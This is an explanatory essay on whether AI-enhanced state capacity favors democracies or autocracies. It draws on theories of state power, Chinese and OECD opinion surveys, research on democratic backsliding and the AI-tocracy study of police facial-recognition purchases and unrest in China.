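# Whether AI-Enhanced State Capacity Favors Democracies or Autocracies

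## What it would mean for AI to favor one kind of government

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognize faces in camera footage, flag suspicious tax returns, answer citizens' questions and remove posts from social media. These uses let a government do more with the officials it already has. Researchers disagree about which governments benefit most. Some think AI gives autocracies a lasting advantage in controlling their populations, and perhaps in serving them. Others think the advantage is smaller than it looks, and that the danger lies mainly in countries that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly autocratic.

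The argument about AI continues an earlier one about the internet. In the early 2000s many scholars expected the internet to be a "liberation technology" for people living under authoritarian rule, and social media's role in the Arab Spring of 2011 seemed to support them. Most of those uprisings did not produce democracies, and attention turned to what rulers could do with the same tools. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), which introduces a special issue of a political science journal, traces this shift. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, and the targeted misinformation around the Brexit vote and the American election of 2016, then showed that digital technology caused problems in democracies too. By the end of the 2010s the usual phrase was "digital authoritarianism", meaning an authoritarian government's use of digital technology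 to watch, repress and manipulate people at home and abroad.

According to the same introduction, we shouldn't ask whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy overall, because the technology works through too many channels for one answer. That is a fair objection to a vague question. A narrower question can avoid this problem, but only if some terms are defined first.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Hanson and Sigman, in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), tie it to a modern state's core jobs of defending its territory, keeping order, maintaining the basic infrastructure of an economy and raising revenue. They identify three dimensions of state capacity, extractive, coercive and administrative, which tend to rise together. A state that can collect an income tax must already have good records, trustworthy officials and some means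 of enforcement, which are also useful to the police and the health ministry.

For AI it helps to cut the concept a little differently:

- **Control** is the ability to detect, deter and suppress opposition.
- **Delivery** is the ability to provide services, payments and public goods accurately and on time.
- **Responsiveness** is acting on what citizens ask for, whether or not they can remove the government.

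Control and delivery roughly match Hanson and Sigman's coercive and administrative dimensions. Responsiveness has no counterpart in their scheme. Although it could be seen as a choice about how to use capacity, it also requires capacity, because a ministry that cannot read a million letters cannot act on them, however willing its minister. AI changes how much work it takes to read them.

Ability and choice are also easy to confuse in taxation. Fukuyama (2013) points out in *What Is Governance?* that the United States taxed far more heavily during the two world wars than in peacetime. Its peacetime tax rate therefore reflects what Americans want from their government, and is a poor measure of how much the government could collect. Likewise, a democracy with no facial recognition on its streets may have the engineers and money to install it, and lack only the permission to do so.

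Much of this work rests on a distinction between two meanings of state power that the sociologist Michael Mann drew in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984). Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take "without routine, institutionalised negotiation with civil society groups". Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. Mann's illustration is the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can have anyone within reach beheaded on a whim. Historical emperors mostly had great despotic power but little infrastructural power. Modern democracies have the reverse, since their leaders cannot execute a critic but can tax nearly everyone's wages at source.

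Mann combines the two kinds of power into four types of state. Feudal states have little of either. Imperial states have despotic power but little infrastructural power. Bureaucratic states, the type closest to today's democracies, have infrastructural power without despotic power, and authoritarian states have both. Mann suspected that authoritarian states give up some infrastructural power for their despotic power. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably did, and neither mobilized its society for the Second World War as thoroughly as Britain did.

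In Mann's account, scribes in Mesopotamia developed writing inside the state to record property and debts, and it helped sustain despotic empires for about two thousand years. Then alphabets and parchment made writing accessible to traders and village priests, and the power of such groups came to rival that of the empires. Techniques can also pass from private groups to the state, as when the Soviet state took over methods of surveillance and accounting that capitalist firms had pioneered. The first user of a technique, including AI, is therefore a poor guide to who will eventually gain from it.

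### Democracy and autocracy

Many researchers who compare countries measure regime type with data from V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate political institutions. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but with too little fairness or freedom of expression and association for the vote to be a real contest. An electoral democracy meets those standards. A liberal democracy also has civil liberties, equality before the law, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

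The count at the end of 2025 was 35 closed autocracies, 57 electoral autocracies, 56 electoral democracies and 31 liberal democracies. Twenty-one countries are so close to the line between autocracy and democracy that measurement error could put them on either side. Many of these are hybrid regimes in the ordinary sense, meaning that they hold elections but lack reliable constraints on whoever wins.

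These criteria do not cover how well public services work. Fukuyama defines governance as the ability to make and enforce rules and deliver services, "regardless of whether that government is democratic or not", because nobody can test whether democracy improves administration if the definition of good administration already includes democracy. Hanson and Sigman exclude despotic power from their measure of state capacity for similar reasons.

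Fukuyama reports an objection from the political scientist Bo Rothstein, who asks whether a state is better governed because its concentration camp guards are efficient and refuse bribes. Fukuyama sets the problem aside because nearly all governments want to provide schools, clinics and safe streets, and one can compare how well they do so. That works for delivery, but the problem remains for control, and saying that a government has more capacity is not praise.

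Because the two dimensions are separate, all four combinations exist. Denmark is a liberal democracy with a highly capable state. Liberia is an electoral democracy where people can vote a president out, but the state struggles to supply roads and electricity far from the capital. Singapore is an electoral autocracy with a famously competent civil service, and Myanmar is a closed autocracy whose government barely functions in much of the country.

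A common measure of state capacity is the World Bank's *Government Effectiveness (GE)* index, which captures perceptions of public services, the civil service, policymaking and the government's credibility. HistorySaid's *China*, a web table that appears to republish the World Bank's scores, ranks Singapore first in the world at 2.26 and Denmark fourth at 2.11. HistorySaid's *ASEAN*, a companion table, ranks Myanmar 199th at −2.13.

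China, the source of most evidence about AI in autocracies, ranks only 53rd, with a score of 0.68. This is lower than its reputation for reach would suggest because the index mostly measures the delivery of public services. A government can be much better at control than at running clinics, and a single score hides the difference.

### What AI adds to a bureaucracy

AI here refers to three kinds of system with different uses in a bureaucracy. Recognition and prediction systems find patterns in large collections of data, which helps officials decide where to look. They match a face to an identity photograph, mark a benefit claim as probably fraudulent, or score a person as likely to cause trouble. They became much more accurate after 2012 with deep learning, in which a program learns its rules from millions of examples instead of having a programmer write them. These systems still make mistakes,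 and their operators must choose between flagging more innocent people and missing more of the people they want to find.

Language models give a government something like an additional clerical staff. They can summarize ten thousand petitions, translate a minority language, draft replies, or find a forbidden opinion in a post that contains no forbidden word. Governments began to use them widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so most published research on AI and political control predates them.

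Agents are language models with access to other software and permission to carry a task through several steps. An agent might search a database, open a case, send a notice and check a week later whether the recipient complied. Agents add to the bureaucracy's workforce, and they object to orders on moral grounds only if their developers have trained them to. This is why Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that rulers could stop needing human enforcers.

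According to *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026), a state could in principle assign an AI agent to watch each citizen. By comparison, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants in its final years, or one for every 60 inhabitants combined.

None of these systems works alone. A face-matching program, for example, is of little use to a police force that has no file of faces to match. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as one layer in a stack that also includes biometric databases, internet filters, device tracking and payment systems, many of them older than modern machine learning. AI adds speed, scale and the ability to adjust from feedback.

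### Four readings of "favors"

Suppose a company supplies the same AI system on the same day to two capable governments, one autocratic and one democratic. Before receiving it, each government carries out 60 of every 100 decisions as its leaders intended. The autocracy has a 4 percent chance of collapsing each year, and the democracy has a 1 percent chance. The autocracy uses the system mainly for control, while the democracy uses it mainly to deliver public services. All the numbers are invented.

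| | Strong autocracy | Strong democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions carried out, before | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Decisions carried out, after | 70 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Yearly chance of collapse, before | 4% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of collapse, after | 2% | 1% |

If AI raises an autocracy's state capacity from 60 to 70 and a democracy's by 15 points, whether it favors autocracy depends on what "favor" means. AI favors autocracy if the word means that autocracies gain in absolute terms, but not if it means that they gain more than democracies do.

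The answer is also yes if the question is whether autocracies last longer. A regime with a constant 4 percent risk of falling each year can expect to survive another 25 years (1 divided by 0.04), and one with a 2 percent risk can expect 50. This result depends on how the autocracy used its added capacity. If the ten-point gain had gone into better hospitals, and citizens had been no more inclined to tolerate the regime afterward, the risk would have stayed at 4 percent and the expected survival at 25 years.

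The remaining meaning of "favor" concerns countries that are not in the table. Suppose that two of twenty states with real elections and weak courts would normally slide into autocracy within a decade, but five do so after all twenty buy the system. Borderline countries would then have tipped toward autocracy, although the figures for the two strong states would not have changed. This could happen even if the strong autocracy gained nothing from the system, perhaps because its police were already monitoring everyone they wanted to watch.

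Each reading matters to different people. A foreign ministry worried about a rival's strength cares which government gained more, but a dissident inside the autocracy is not reassured that a democracy elsewhere gained 15 points.

They also require different evidence. For example, the *AI-tocracy* study of facial recognition purchases by Chinese police can show that an autocracy gained, but it cannot show which kind of government gained more because its data include no democracies. Evidence about survival is scarcest, because regimes last for decades and deep learning has been in use for little more than one decade. Claims about survival therefore depend on arguments about what keeps a ruler in power and whether AI supplies more of it.

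### The two positions

The familiar case for an autocratic advantage comes from *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018), in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. He argues that dictatorships lost the twentieth century because nobody at the center could handle all the information that flowed there. He thinks machine learning reverses this disadvantage, helping dictatorships more than democracies, because it improves with more data and a government that ignores privacy can pool the records of a billion people.

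Nicholas Wright, writing in *Foreign Affairs* the same year, is more concerned with survival. Theorists had long held that a government must either free its people or keep them poor. Wright thinks AI lets governments avoid this choice by censoring selectively, so that commercially useful information still gets through, and by predicting dissent so pervasively that people censor themselves. Wright is guardedly optimistic about established democracies. *The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, also in *Foreign Affairs*, adds that software can rival the Stasi's methods without needing as many employees.

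Carrozza and colleagues made the skeptical case in June 2026 for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). They accept that surveillance has made it harder to organize anonymously in China and that it supports repression on an enormous scale in Xinjiang. Yet recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising, and protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 despite heavy censorship. They argue that this is because surveillance makes protest riskier but does not address the unpaid wages and seized land that cause it. Heavy monitoring may even erode the public trust that a regime needs.

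These skeptics hold that AI has neither perfected nor weakened control in established autocracies. But they are alarmed about countries that are still becoming autocracies, whose governments could never have built China's apparatus of control but can now buy key parts of it ready-made.

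## Whether good performance keeps governments in power

People often tolerate a government because it runs things well. If AI helps a government run things better, it may also help that government stay in power. An autocracy could therefore gain from AI even without using it for surveillance, just by using it to pay pensions on time and mend roads. How much it would gain depends on how much good performance helps keep governments in power.

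### Why people accept a government

**Performance legitimacy** is acceptance of a government because of its results, such as rising wages or a clinic that has medicine. **Procedural legitimacy** is acceptance of a government because of how it came to office and how it makes decisions. For example, a voter may dislike the new president but accept him because she thinks the count was honest. People also obey out of fear or habit, but neither is a form of acceptance, since frightened people obey to avoid the consequences of disobeying, and people who obey out of habit have never asked whether the government deserves it.

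These motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because all of them lead people to pay their taxes and stay home on the day of a protest. But different events would weaken each one. A long recession could turn people against a government they accepted for its results, while a rigged election would matter more to people who accepted it for its procedures. People who obeyed out of fear might rebel once the police stopped coming, and people who were merely obedient might rebel after seeing their neighbors disobey. Most people probably have a mixture of these motives, and people with any of them may tell a pollster that they are satisfied with the government.

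According to *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy*, a research summary from CDDRL, a Stanford center that studies democracy and development, autocracies by definition cannot have procedural legitimacy. That is true if the procedure has to be a free election, but subjects may also accept a hereditary king because of how he came to the throne. A party that won power in a civil war, as China's did, has less of this kind of legitimacy, which is why so much of the argument about China concerns the government's performance.

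### From better services to longer rule

The argument that AI prolongs a regime by improving its performance has five steps:

1. AI improves what the government delivers.
2. Citizens notice the improvement.
3. They credit the government with it.
4. The credit becomes support for the regime.
5. The support makes the regime last longer.

The argument needs all five steps to hold. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have only a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Studies of particular programs can test whether AI improves services. Evidence on the other steps comes mainly from older improvements, such as health insurance and paved roads. That evidence is still relevant to AI because a pensioner whose payment arrives on time may not know or care what software processed it.

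"Support" means different things in democracies and autocracies. In a democracy, a good record may get a prime minister reelected without increasing support for democracy itself. In a one-party state, the party and the regime are nearly the same thing, so credit or blame for one also goes to the other.

### What Chinese citizens tell pollsters

Harvard's Ash Center has the longest independent record of Chinese opinion about government. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports on eight waves of the center's survey between 2003 and 2016. (CCP stands for the Chinese Communist Party.) A Chinese polling firm interviewed more than 31,000 people face to face, in cities and villages, and asked them to rate each level of government from 1 ("very dissatisfied") to 4 ("very satisfied"). The table gives the percentage who chose 3 or 4.

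| Level of government | 2003 | 2011 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 86.1 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Provincial | 75.0 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| County | 52.0 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 73.9 |
| Township | 43.6 | 63.8 | 54.8 | 70.2 |

In every wave of the survey, Chinese respondents were happier with the central government than with their township government, though the gap shrank from 42 points in 2003 to 23 by 2016. Americans and citizens of many other democracies tend to be happier with their local government than with their national one.

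The sample's one large omission, noted in *Long-term survey reveals Chinese satisfaction* (2020), is migrants, the rural-born workers who often lack full access to public services in the cities where they live.

The surveys are good evidence that Chinese citizens notice what their governments deliver. They began just as Hu Jintao's government was extending welfare to the countryside, and between 2005 and 2011 the share of villagers with basic medical insurance rose from 32 to 83 percent. Satisfaction rose most among the people those policies were meant to help. In inland rural areas, the average rating of township government rose by 0.78 points on the four-point scale between 2003 and 2016, compared with 0.19 points in coastal rural areas. The differences between regions and between income groups largely disappear once Cunningham and colleagues control for local social spending, roads and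 the income gap between town and country, which suggests that people were responding to the services themselves.

People also noticed changes in air quality. In a separate survey in June 2016, their ratings of local air tracked the pollution that monitors had measured in their city that day, and those who thought the air was bad rated local government lower on protecting the environment. But people had become used to their city's usual level of pollution. They reported being happier with their lives on days when the air was cleaner than the yearly average, and the average itself mattered less. If people respond to AI in the same way, a government that uses it to speed up its offices will get credit for a while and then have to improve them again. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of popular support a "double-edged sword" for the party, because citizens who are used to progress expect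 more of it.

Public services cannot explain everything in the table. Satisfaction with township governments rose by 15 points between January 2015 and March 2016, and services seldom improve that fast. Xi Jinping's campaign against corruption may explain some of the rise, since the share of respondents who thought local officials were clean grew from 44 to 65 percent over the same period. Some of it may also reflect a growing reluctance to criticize officials.

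### How many people hide their criticism

**Preference falsification** means hiding one's real political views out of fear. Researchers can estimate how common it is with a list experiment, which lets people report a dangerous opinion without revealing that they personally hold it.

Suppose a pollster divides 200 people at random into two groups of 100. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person says how many are true, but not which ones. Their answers add up to 150. The other group sees the same three statements plus "I support the government", and its answers add up to 215. Because the groups were chosen at random, the extra 65 must come from the added statement, apart from random error, so about 65 percent of people support the government. If 90 percent say they do when the pollster asks directly, about 25 percent are hiding their real view, though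 nobody can tell who they are.

The method protects people only if the harmless statements are well chosen. Someone who answers "none" reveals that she does not support the government, so pollsters pick statements such that few people would reject all of them.

Political scientists at the University of Southern California (USC) ran such experiments online in China in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each time. They matched their samples to the Chinese census by age, gender, income and province. When they asked directly in June, 94 percent of respondents said they supported Xi, and 86 percent said China's system of government was the best for the country. In the list experiments, support for Xi fell to between 65 and 70 percent, and support for the system to just over 50 percent. USC Dornsife, the university's college of arts and sciences, puts support for the party at 50 to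 70 percent, compared with the 90 percent found in ordinary polls.

The answers about protest changed even more. When asked directly, only 8 percent of people who said they would not join a protest gave fear as the reason. The list experiments indicated that nearly 40 percent of respondents were staying away out of fear. The true figure may be higher, since some people probably worried that the authorities could see their answers to an online list too.

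Other researchers have found much smaller gaps. Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, cites a list experiment that Wenfang Tang placed in the World Values Survey in 2013, in which trust in the national government was only 4 points lower than in direct questioning. The USC team thinks Tang's design did too little to hide people's individual answers. Some of the harmless statements were easy to check, such as whether someone goes to a sports match every week, and interviewers elsewhere have seen people count off the items on their fingers. These criticisms are reasonable, but they don't prove that the higher estimate is right. Answers can also be distorted for reasons other than fear. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, raises the concern that some respondents treat a survey as a test with correct answers, as they did with questions on party ideology at school.

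The list experiments cast doubt on the Ash Center's very high figures for the central government, but less on its findings about townships. In 2003 more than half of respondents told an interviewer in person that they were dissatisfied with their township government, so people evidently felt free to complain about it. Fear also cannot easily explain why satisfaction rose most in the places that had gained most from new spending. Even on the USC figures, half or more of the population supports the government. The Chinese government does seem to gain support from its performance, though less than direct surveys suggest.

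All of this evidence dates from 2020 or earlier, before language models reached government offices. Later surveys use different questions. Dong, Kafura and colleagues surveyed people between April and June 2025 for *Chinese Public Broadly Confident in China's Economy* and found general confidence in the economy despite a property slump and weak consumer spending. The finding is less useful because no one knows how many respondents were hiding their doubts.

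### Better services and trust in democracies

In democracies, where people can say what they think, the link between services and trust is weak, at least for national governments. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey of 33 member countries, most of them rich democracies. On average, 40 percent of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government, and 43 percent had little or none. In an American survey that asked the same question in spring 2026, only 27 percent trusted the federal government, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies*.

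In the countries with data for all three waves of the OECD survey, satisfaction with administrative services, such as issuing identity cards, rose from 64 percent in 2021 to 65 percent in 2023 and 67 percent in 2025. Over the same period, trust in national government fell from 43.2 percent to 40.8 percent, then recovered to 42.7 percent, slightly below where it began.

One reason is that people credit the civil service and local government more than the national government. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who are satisfied with administrative services are 5.4 points more likely to trust the civil service and 4.1 points more likely to trust local government. Trust in the national government is much more closely tied to whether people think it uses good evidence, weighs the interests of future generations and listens. The survey's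 widest gap in trust, 47 points, is between people who feel that the political system gives them a voice and people who do not. These are correlations, and people who already trust the government may rate its services more favorably. Still, they give little reason to expect that faster services will make a national government popular.

The public can also be slow to credit a government for good performance. Greek unemployment fell from a peak of 27 percent during the debt crisis of the 2010s to 8.5 percent in 2025, and the government cut the time it takes to issue a new pension. Yet trust in the Greek government dropped again between 2023 and 2025. The OECD suggests that opinion may lag behind events, and that trust recovers slowly where it has long been low.

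Another difficulty is that many people doubt governments will use AI well. The OECD asked people about six possible outcomes of government AI, including lower costs, fair treatment and protection of personal data. Forty-three percent were confident that it would bring services better suited to their needs, but 35 percent were not confident of any of the six. Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that 40 percent of adults in Britain trust public bodies to use AI responsibly.

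Optimists usually cite Estonia. *Why Democracy Needs to Go Digital* (Dhakal 2025) credits the country's move to online services, starting in 2001, with reducing corruption and increasing trust in government. But despite two decades of good digital services, Estonia is one of the countries where the OECD found that more than 40 percent of people have low confidence in their government's use of AI.

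### Whether poor delivery causes democratic backsliding

Some researchers think that low trust endangers democracy itself, as well as ministers' jobs. *Delivering for Democracy* (Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni, 2025) argues that governments must deliver for their citizens to rebuild support for democracy and prevent backsliding, the weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. It combines ten data sources covering 650,000 people and finds that satisfaction with democracy rises and falls with the economy. In Argentina, Brazil, Greece and Spain, satisfaction has followed this pattern since 2005, dropping sharply in each crisis.

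They also explain why democracies find it hard to deliver results. Many bodies, including courts and second chambers, can block a policy. Politicians gain little from a bridge that will open under their successor, and residents can sue to stop it. Disappointed voters then refuse to pay for public projects, which makes government work worse and disappoints them further. AI could relieve only part of this, such as the slow paperwork for a bridge, because it can't remove a veto.

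*Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (Carothers and Hartnett, 2024) questions whether disappointment with government performance leads to backsliding. It examines twelve countries that backslid in the previous two decades, including Hungary, India, Poland, Turkey and the United States, over the five years before the responsible leader was elected. Inequality fell in eight of the twelve and was roughly steady in the others. Poverty fell in nine. Only Brazil, Hungary and Tunisia had a major economic downturn, and Poland's economy was doing very well.

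Most voters in these countries did not choose to give up democracy either. Only Rodrigo Duterte, Donald Trump and Jair Bolsonaro campaigned on specific promises to act against democratic institutions. The other leaders presented themselves as reformers, or at least as a change. Carothers and Hartnett conclude that the main failure of these democracies was failing to restrain ambitious leaders.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as delivery. If it includes safety and honest government as well as growth, more of the twelve cases fit. Anger about corruption helped bring down the governing parties in Brazil, India and Mexico, and fear of crime helped Nayib Bukele win in El Salvador. Yet El Salvador's murder rate had been falling for three years when Bukele was elected, and Duterte built a campaign around a drug problem that was fairly minor. Voters' beliefs about their government's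 performance mattered more than the performance itself. This is a problem for the idea that AI could protect democracy by improving services, since voters would have to believe in the improvements despite a hostile campaign.

The two sides also measure different things. Fukuyama and colleagues show that bad times make people unhappy with democracy, but dissatisfaction is not yet backsliding. *Beyond Performance* (2025), a reply to them, makes this objection and adds that democracy has lasted in some weak economies and eroded in strong ones. Carothers and Hartnett examined only countries that did backslide, so their study can show that a downturn isn't necessary for backsliding, but not whether it makes backsliding more likely.

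We can't tell whether downturns raise the risk of backsliding by looking only at the twelve backsliders. Suppose, hypothetically, that 108 other democracies did not backslide, and that 12 of them had a major downturn. Then 3 of the 15 countries with a downturn backslid (20 percent), compared with 9 of the 105 without one (about 9 percent). A downturn would more than double the risk, even though most backsliders never had one. If 27 of the 108 had a downturn instead, the risk would be 10 percent either way.

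Both sides have since been cautious. In *Democratic Backsliding Is Not Universal*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies, Magaloni says that citizens have not abandoned democracy but want it to work better. In *When Institutions Fail, Protest Becomes the Last Line of Democratic Defense*, an interview with the same center, Carothers says that we still do not fully understand backsliding.

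Performance may matter more once a backsliding leader is in office. Bukele's approval has at times passed 90 percent, and he won reelection in 2024 with almost 85 percent of the vote, largely because Salvadorans feel safer. Carothers and Hartnett warn against taking such popularity at face value, because most of these leaders control much of what voters hear. Before Turkey's election in 2023, a state television channel gave President Erdoğan's campaign 32 hours of coverage and his main challenger 32 minutes. But where voters really are satisfied, better services could help any elected leader, even one who is dismantling the courts.

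### When the results stop coming

Many people think that democracies withstand poor performance better than autocracies do. When an autocracy that justifies its rule by its results performs badly, disappointed citizens have no other party to turn to, so they blame the regime itself. Voters in a democracy can replace the government and keep the system.

Greece illustrates the democratic half of this claim. The country lost a quarter of its 2008 output, and in 2012 only 7 percent of Greeks tended to trust their government. In 2015 voters elected a new government that promised to end austerity. It accepted another bailout with more austerity, and voters later removed it too. Greece remained a democracy throughout. In Tunisia, after a decade of economic disappointment, voters elected Kais Saied, a constitutional scholar who promised to give power back to the people, and in 2021 he overturned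 the democratic order. Replacing a government protects democracy only if something restrains the new one. In all twelve countries that Carothers and Hartnett studied, the government that later eroded democracy came to power through an election, and voters in Poland and Brazil later voted such governments out.

China's experience of COVID gives some support to the other half of the claim, that autocracies are vulnerable when they perform badly. *Breakthrough Research Shows Growing Public Satisfaction with Chinese Government*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, reports that trust in the government rose between February and May 2020, after it had contained the first outbreak. Years of lockdowns followed. In *China from the Ground Up*, a series of sixteen surveys from the University of California San Diego, Liu and Guang conclude that mismanagement of the pandemic seriously damaged the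 party's legitimacy.

Autocracies can limit such damage, however, partly by letting local officials take the blame. The Ash Center's figures fit this, since people unhappy with their township mostly remained satisfied with Beijing. Xi's campaign against corruption, which punished more than 100,000 officials, even turned their failings into a success for the center. But it is harder to blame a township for a policy that everyone knows came from the top. Carrozza and colleagues point out that demonstrators against lockdowns in 2022 criticized the central leadership directly. AI could make this problem worse for Beijing, because it could less plausibly blame a local clerk if a national system refused someone's pension.

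Nationalism can also help rulers stay in power, and one who can blame hardship on a foreign rival may lose little support over it. In The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade*, a survey of 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, respondents backed retaliation against new American tariffs even if it hurt China's economy. But people often promise pollsters sacrifices they have not yet had to make, and it is unclear how long their patience would last in a real slump.

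A government that has lost support can still use force. The Chinese government detained protesters in 2022, gave up most of its COVID restrictions within weeks, and stayed in power. If the USC estimate is right, fear keeps about two in five Chinese citizens from protesting, whatever they think of their public services. Using AI to improve services would probably win an autocracy some real support and let it rely less on fear, but there is little evidence that better services would decide whether it survives.

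## Whether AI surveillance reduces dissent

A government that cannot win people over may still be able to stop them from acting on their discontent. Most writers who expect AI to favor autocracies mean this kind of control, and they usually point to China's surveillance cameras. Counting those cameras is much easier than telling how many protests they have prevented.

### How surveillance turns into control

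Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, describe how surveillance spread in China. In the early 2000s, police used cameras and identity-card scanners to watch places such as transport hubs and internet cafes. By the end of that decade, cameras covered urban neighborhoods, and from the mid-2010s smartphones added records of people's movements, messages and contacts.

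Police then have to identify the people in these records, for instance with facial recognition, because footage of a crowd is of little use if they don't know who is in it.

Once police have a name, they can link it to other records. Officers in a southern Chinese city told Chen and Zhan in 2022 that city-level authorities could get phone records, text messages and location data directly, but needed approval from a provincial command center to get data from the messaging app WeChat. The officers preferred location data because they found it convenient and accurate.

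Software can also monitor the linked records and alert police when something changes. For example, a man may have complained to higher authorities for years about the demolition of his house. If his phone leaves his home district the day before a national political meeting, the software can alert police while he is still on the train, and officers can meet him at the next station. Such **targeted repression**, meaning force or harassment against particular individuals, can save police from having to confront a crowd later.

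Surveillance can deter protests even when police take no action, because people who expect cameras to identify them may decide not to protest. Deterrence could prevent far more protests than arrests do, but it works only on people who know about the surveillance and believe that police will act on it. Police can arrest an organizer who had no idea that they were tracking his phone.

### Facial recognition and unrest

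The main evidence that AI reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. Its data on unrest cover 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from the world's news. *AI-tocracy* also uses 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies awarded to facial recognition companies, found by searching almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One of these contracts, from 2018, required a system for a city police department in Heilongjiang province to cover at least 30 million people.

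When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the recruits went into desk jobs.

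If police buy AI where unrest is high, the prefectures with the most AI will tend to have the most unrest, and a simple comparison would make AI appear to have no effect on unrest or to increase it. To get around this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects the amount of unrest but which police cannot influence.

A storm may keep people at home, slow down the police, or cause damage that people then protest about. Because the researchers could not know in advance which weather conditions would matter, they took 18 weather measurements and their combinations and used LASSO, a statistical procedure that selects a few useful predictors from many. They also included whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because weather makes little difference when nobody wants to protest. Weather alone predicted local unrest poorly, and the top predictor was thunder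 on days with unrest elsewhere.

The result was a prediction, for each prefecture and quarter, of how much unrest the weather would produce. Weather is "favorable" to unrest when that prediction is high. The test was whether favorable weather produced less unrest in places where police had already accumulated more AI. In simplified form, the equation is:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × favorable weather + *c* × (AI × favorable weather)

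"AI" is the total amount of AI the local police had bought by the end of the previous quarter. The coefficient *b* is the effect of favorable weather in a prefecture with an average amount of AI, and *c* is the change in that effect when the amount is one standard deviation higher. The full equation also controls for lasting differences between prefectures and for changes that affected the whole country in a given quarter. If AI helps police control unrest, *c* should be negative.

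The table shows how much unrest rose, in standard deviations, when the weather became one standard deviation more favorable. Each row comes from a separate calculation.

| What the prefecture had bought | With an average amount | With one standard deviation more |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Police AI combined with cameras | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| AI for non-police bodies | 0.94 | 0.89 |

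More police AI reduced the effect of favorable weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with cameras reduced it by more than half. Cameras without AI had no clear effect, which suggests that the ability to identify people helped the police.

The figures for non-police bodies, such as hospitals, schools and public banks, serve as a placebo test. If prefectures that buy a lot of AI are calmer only because they have richer or better governments, AI bought by these bodies should appear to reduce unrest too. Its effect was small and could easily be due to chance. Beraja and colleagues also found no sign that weather has less effect on unrest in places with recent unrest even without AI, as it might if officials there crack down in other ways.

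However, the main estimate, a reduction of 0.23, is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from roughly zero to 0.45, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a halving. With full controls for local income, population and government revenue, the reduction is 0.27 and a little more certain. The margins of error for police and non-police AI also overlap, so the placebo test is less decisive than it looks in the table.

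Another limit is that the study shows AI dampening unrest only at times when the weather would have increased it. It does not measure how much AI reduced unrest in China overall. In average weather, a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI had almost as much unrest as other prefectures (only 0.008 standard deviations less), but this difference is not an estimate of AI's effect, since police buy AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues say that their findings do not mean that AI is the main source of China's political stability.

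### What the police contracts did for AI companies

The other half of the study concerns the companies. A company that works for the police gets money and access to large amounts of police data, and it can use both to develop products for other customers. The study classifies a contract as politically motivated if a security agency awarded it in a prefecture where unrest was above the median in the previous quarter. It acknowledges that this is a proxy, because political motives do not appear in contracts.

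Two years after its first politically motivated contract, a company had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the additional products were for commercial customers. Before the contract, these companies had not been growing faster than the others. They also released nearly 10 more products than companies whose first contract came from a non-police body in a place with similar unrest, or about 4 more after adjusting for the size of the company and the contract.

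Winning such a contract also roughly tripled a company's likelihood of starting to export. Few of these companies exported anything, so the increase was only 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The researchers found 176 export deals among 7,837 companies.

Beraja and colleagues argue that unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases help companies improve it, and the better AI makes the next round of unrest easier to suppress. In facial recognition, the ruler's wish for control seems to have encouraged innovation. Economists have generally expected autocracies to be bad at innovation, because new technology can threaten the ruler and because entrepreneurs fear that the ruler will seize their companies.

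The findings don't imply that autocracies innovate more than democracies. The paper's comparisons include the American military research agency DARPA, whose spending helped create the internet, and Israel's military, which supports a large technology industry. Beraja told MIT's news office that the study does not contradict the research linking democratic institutions to faster growth (Dizikes 2023, *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*). The software count also gives minor and important products equal weight. Because the data cover only facial recognition companies, they can't show whether the boom drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI.

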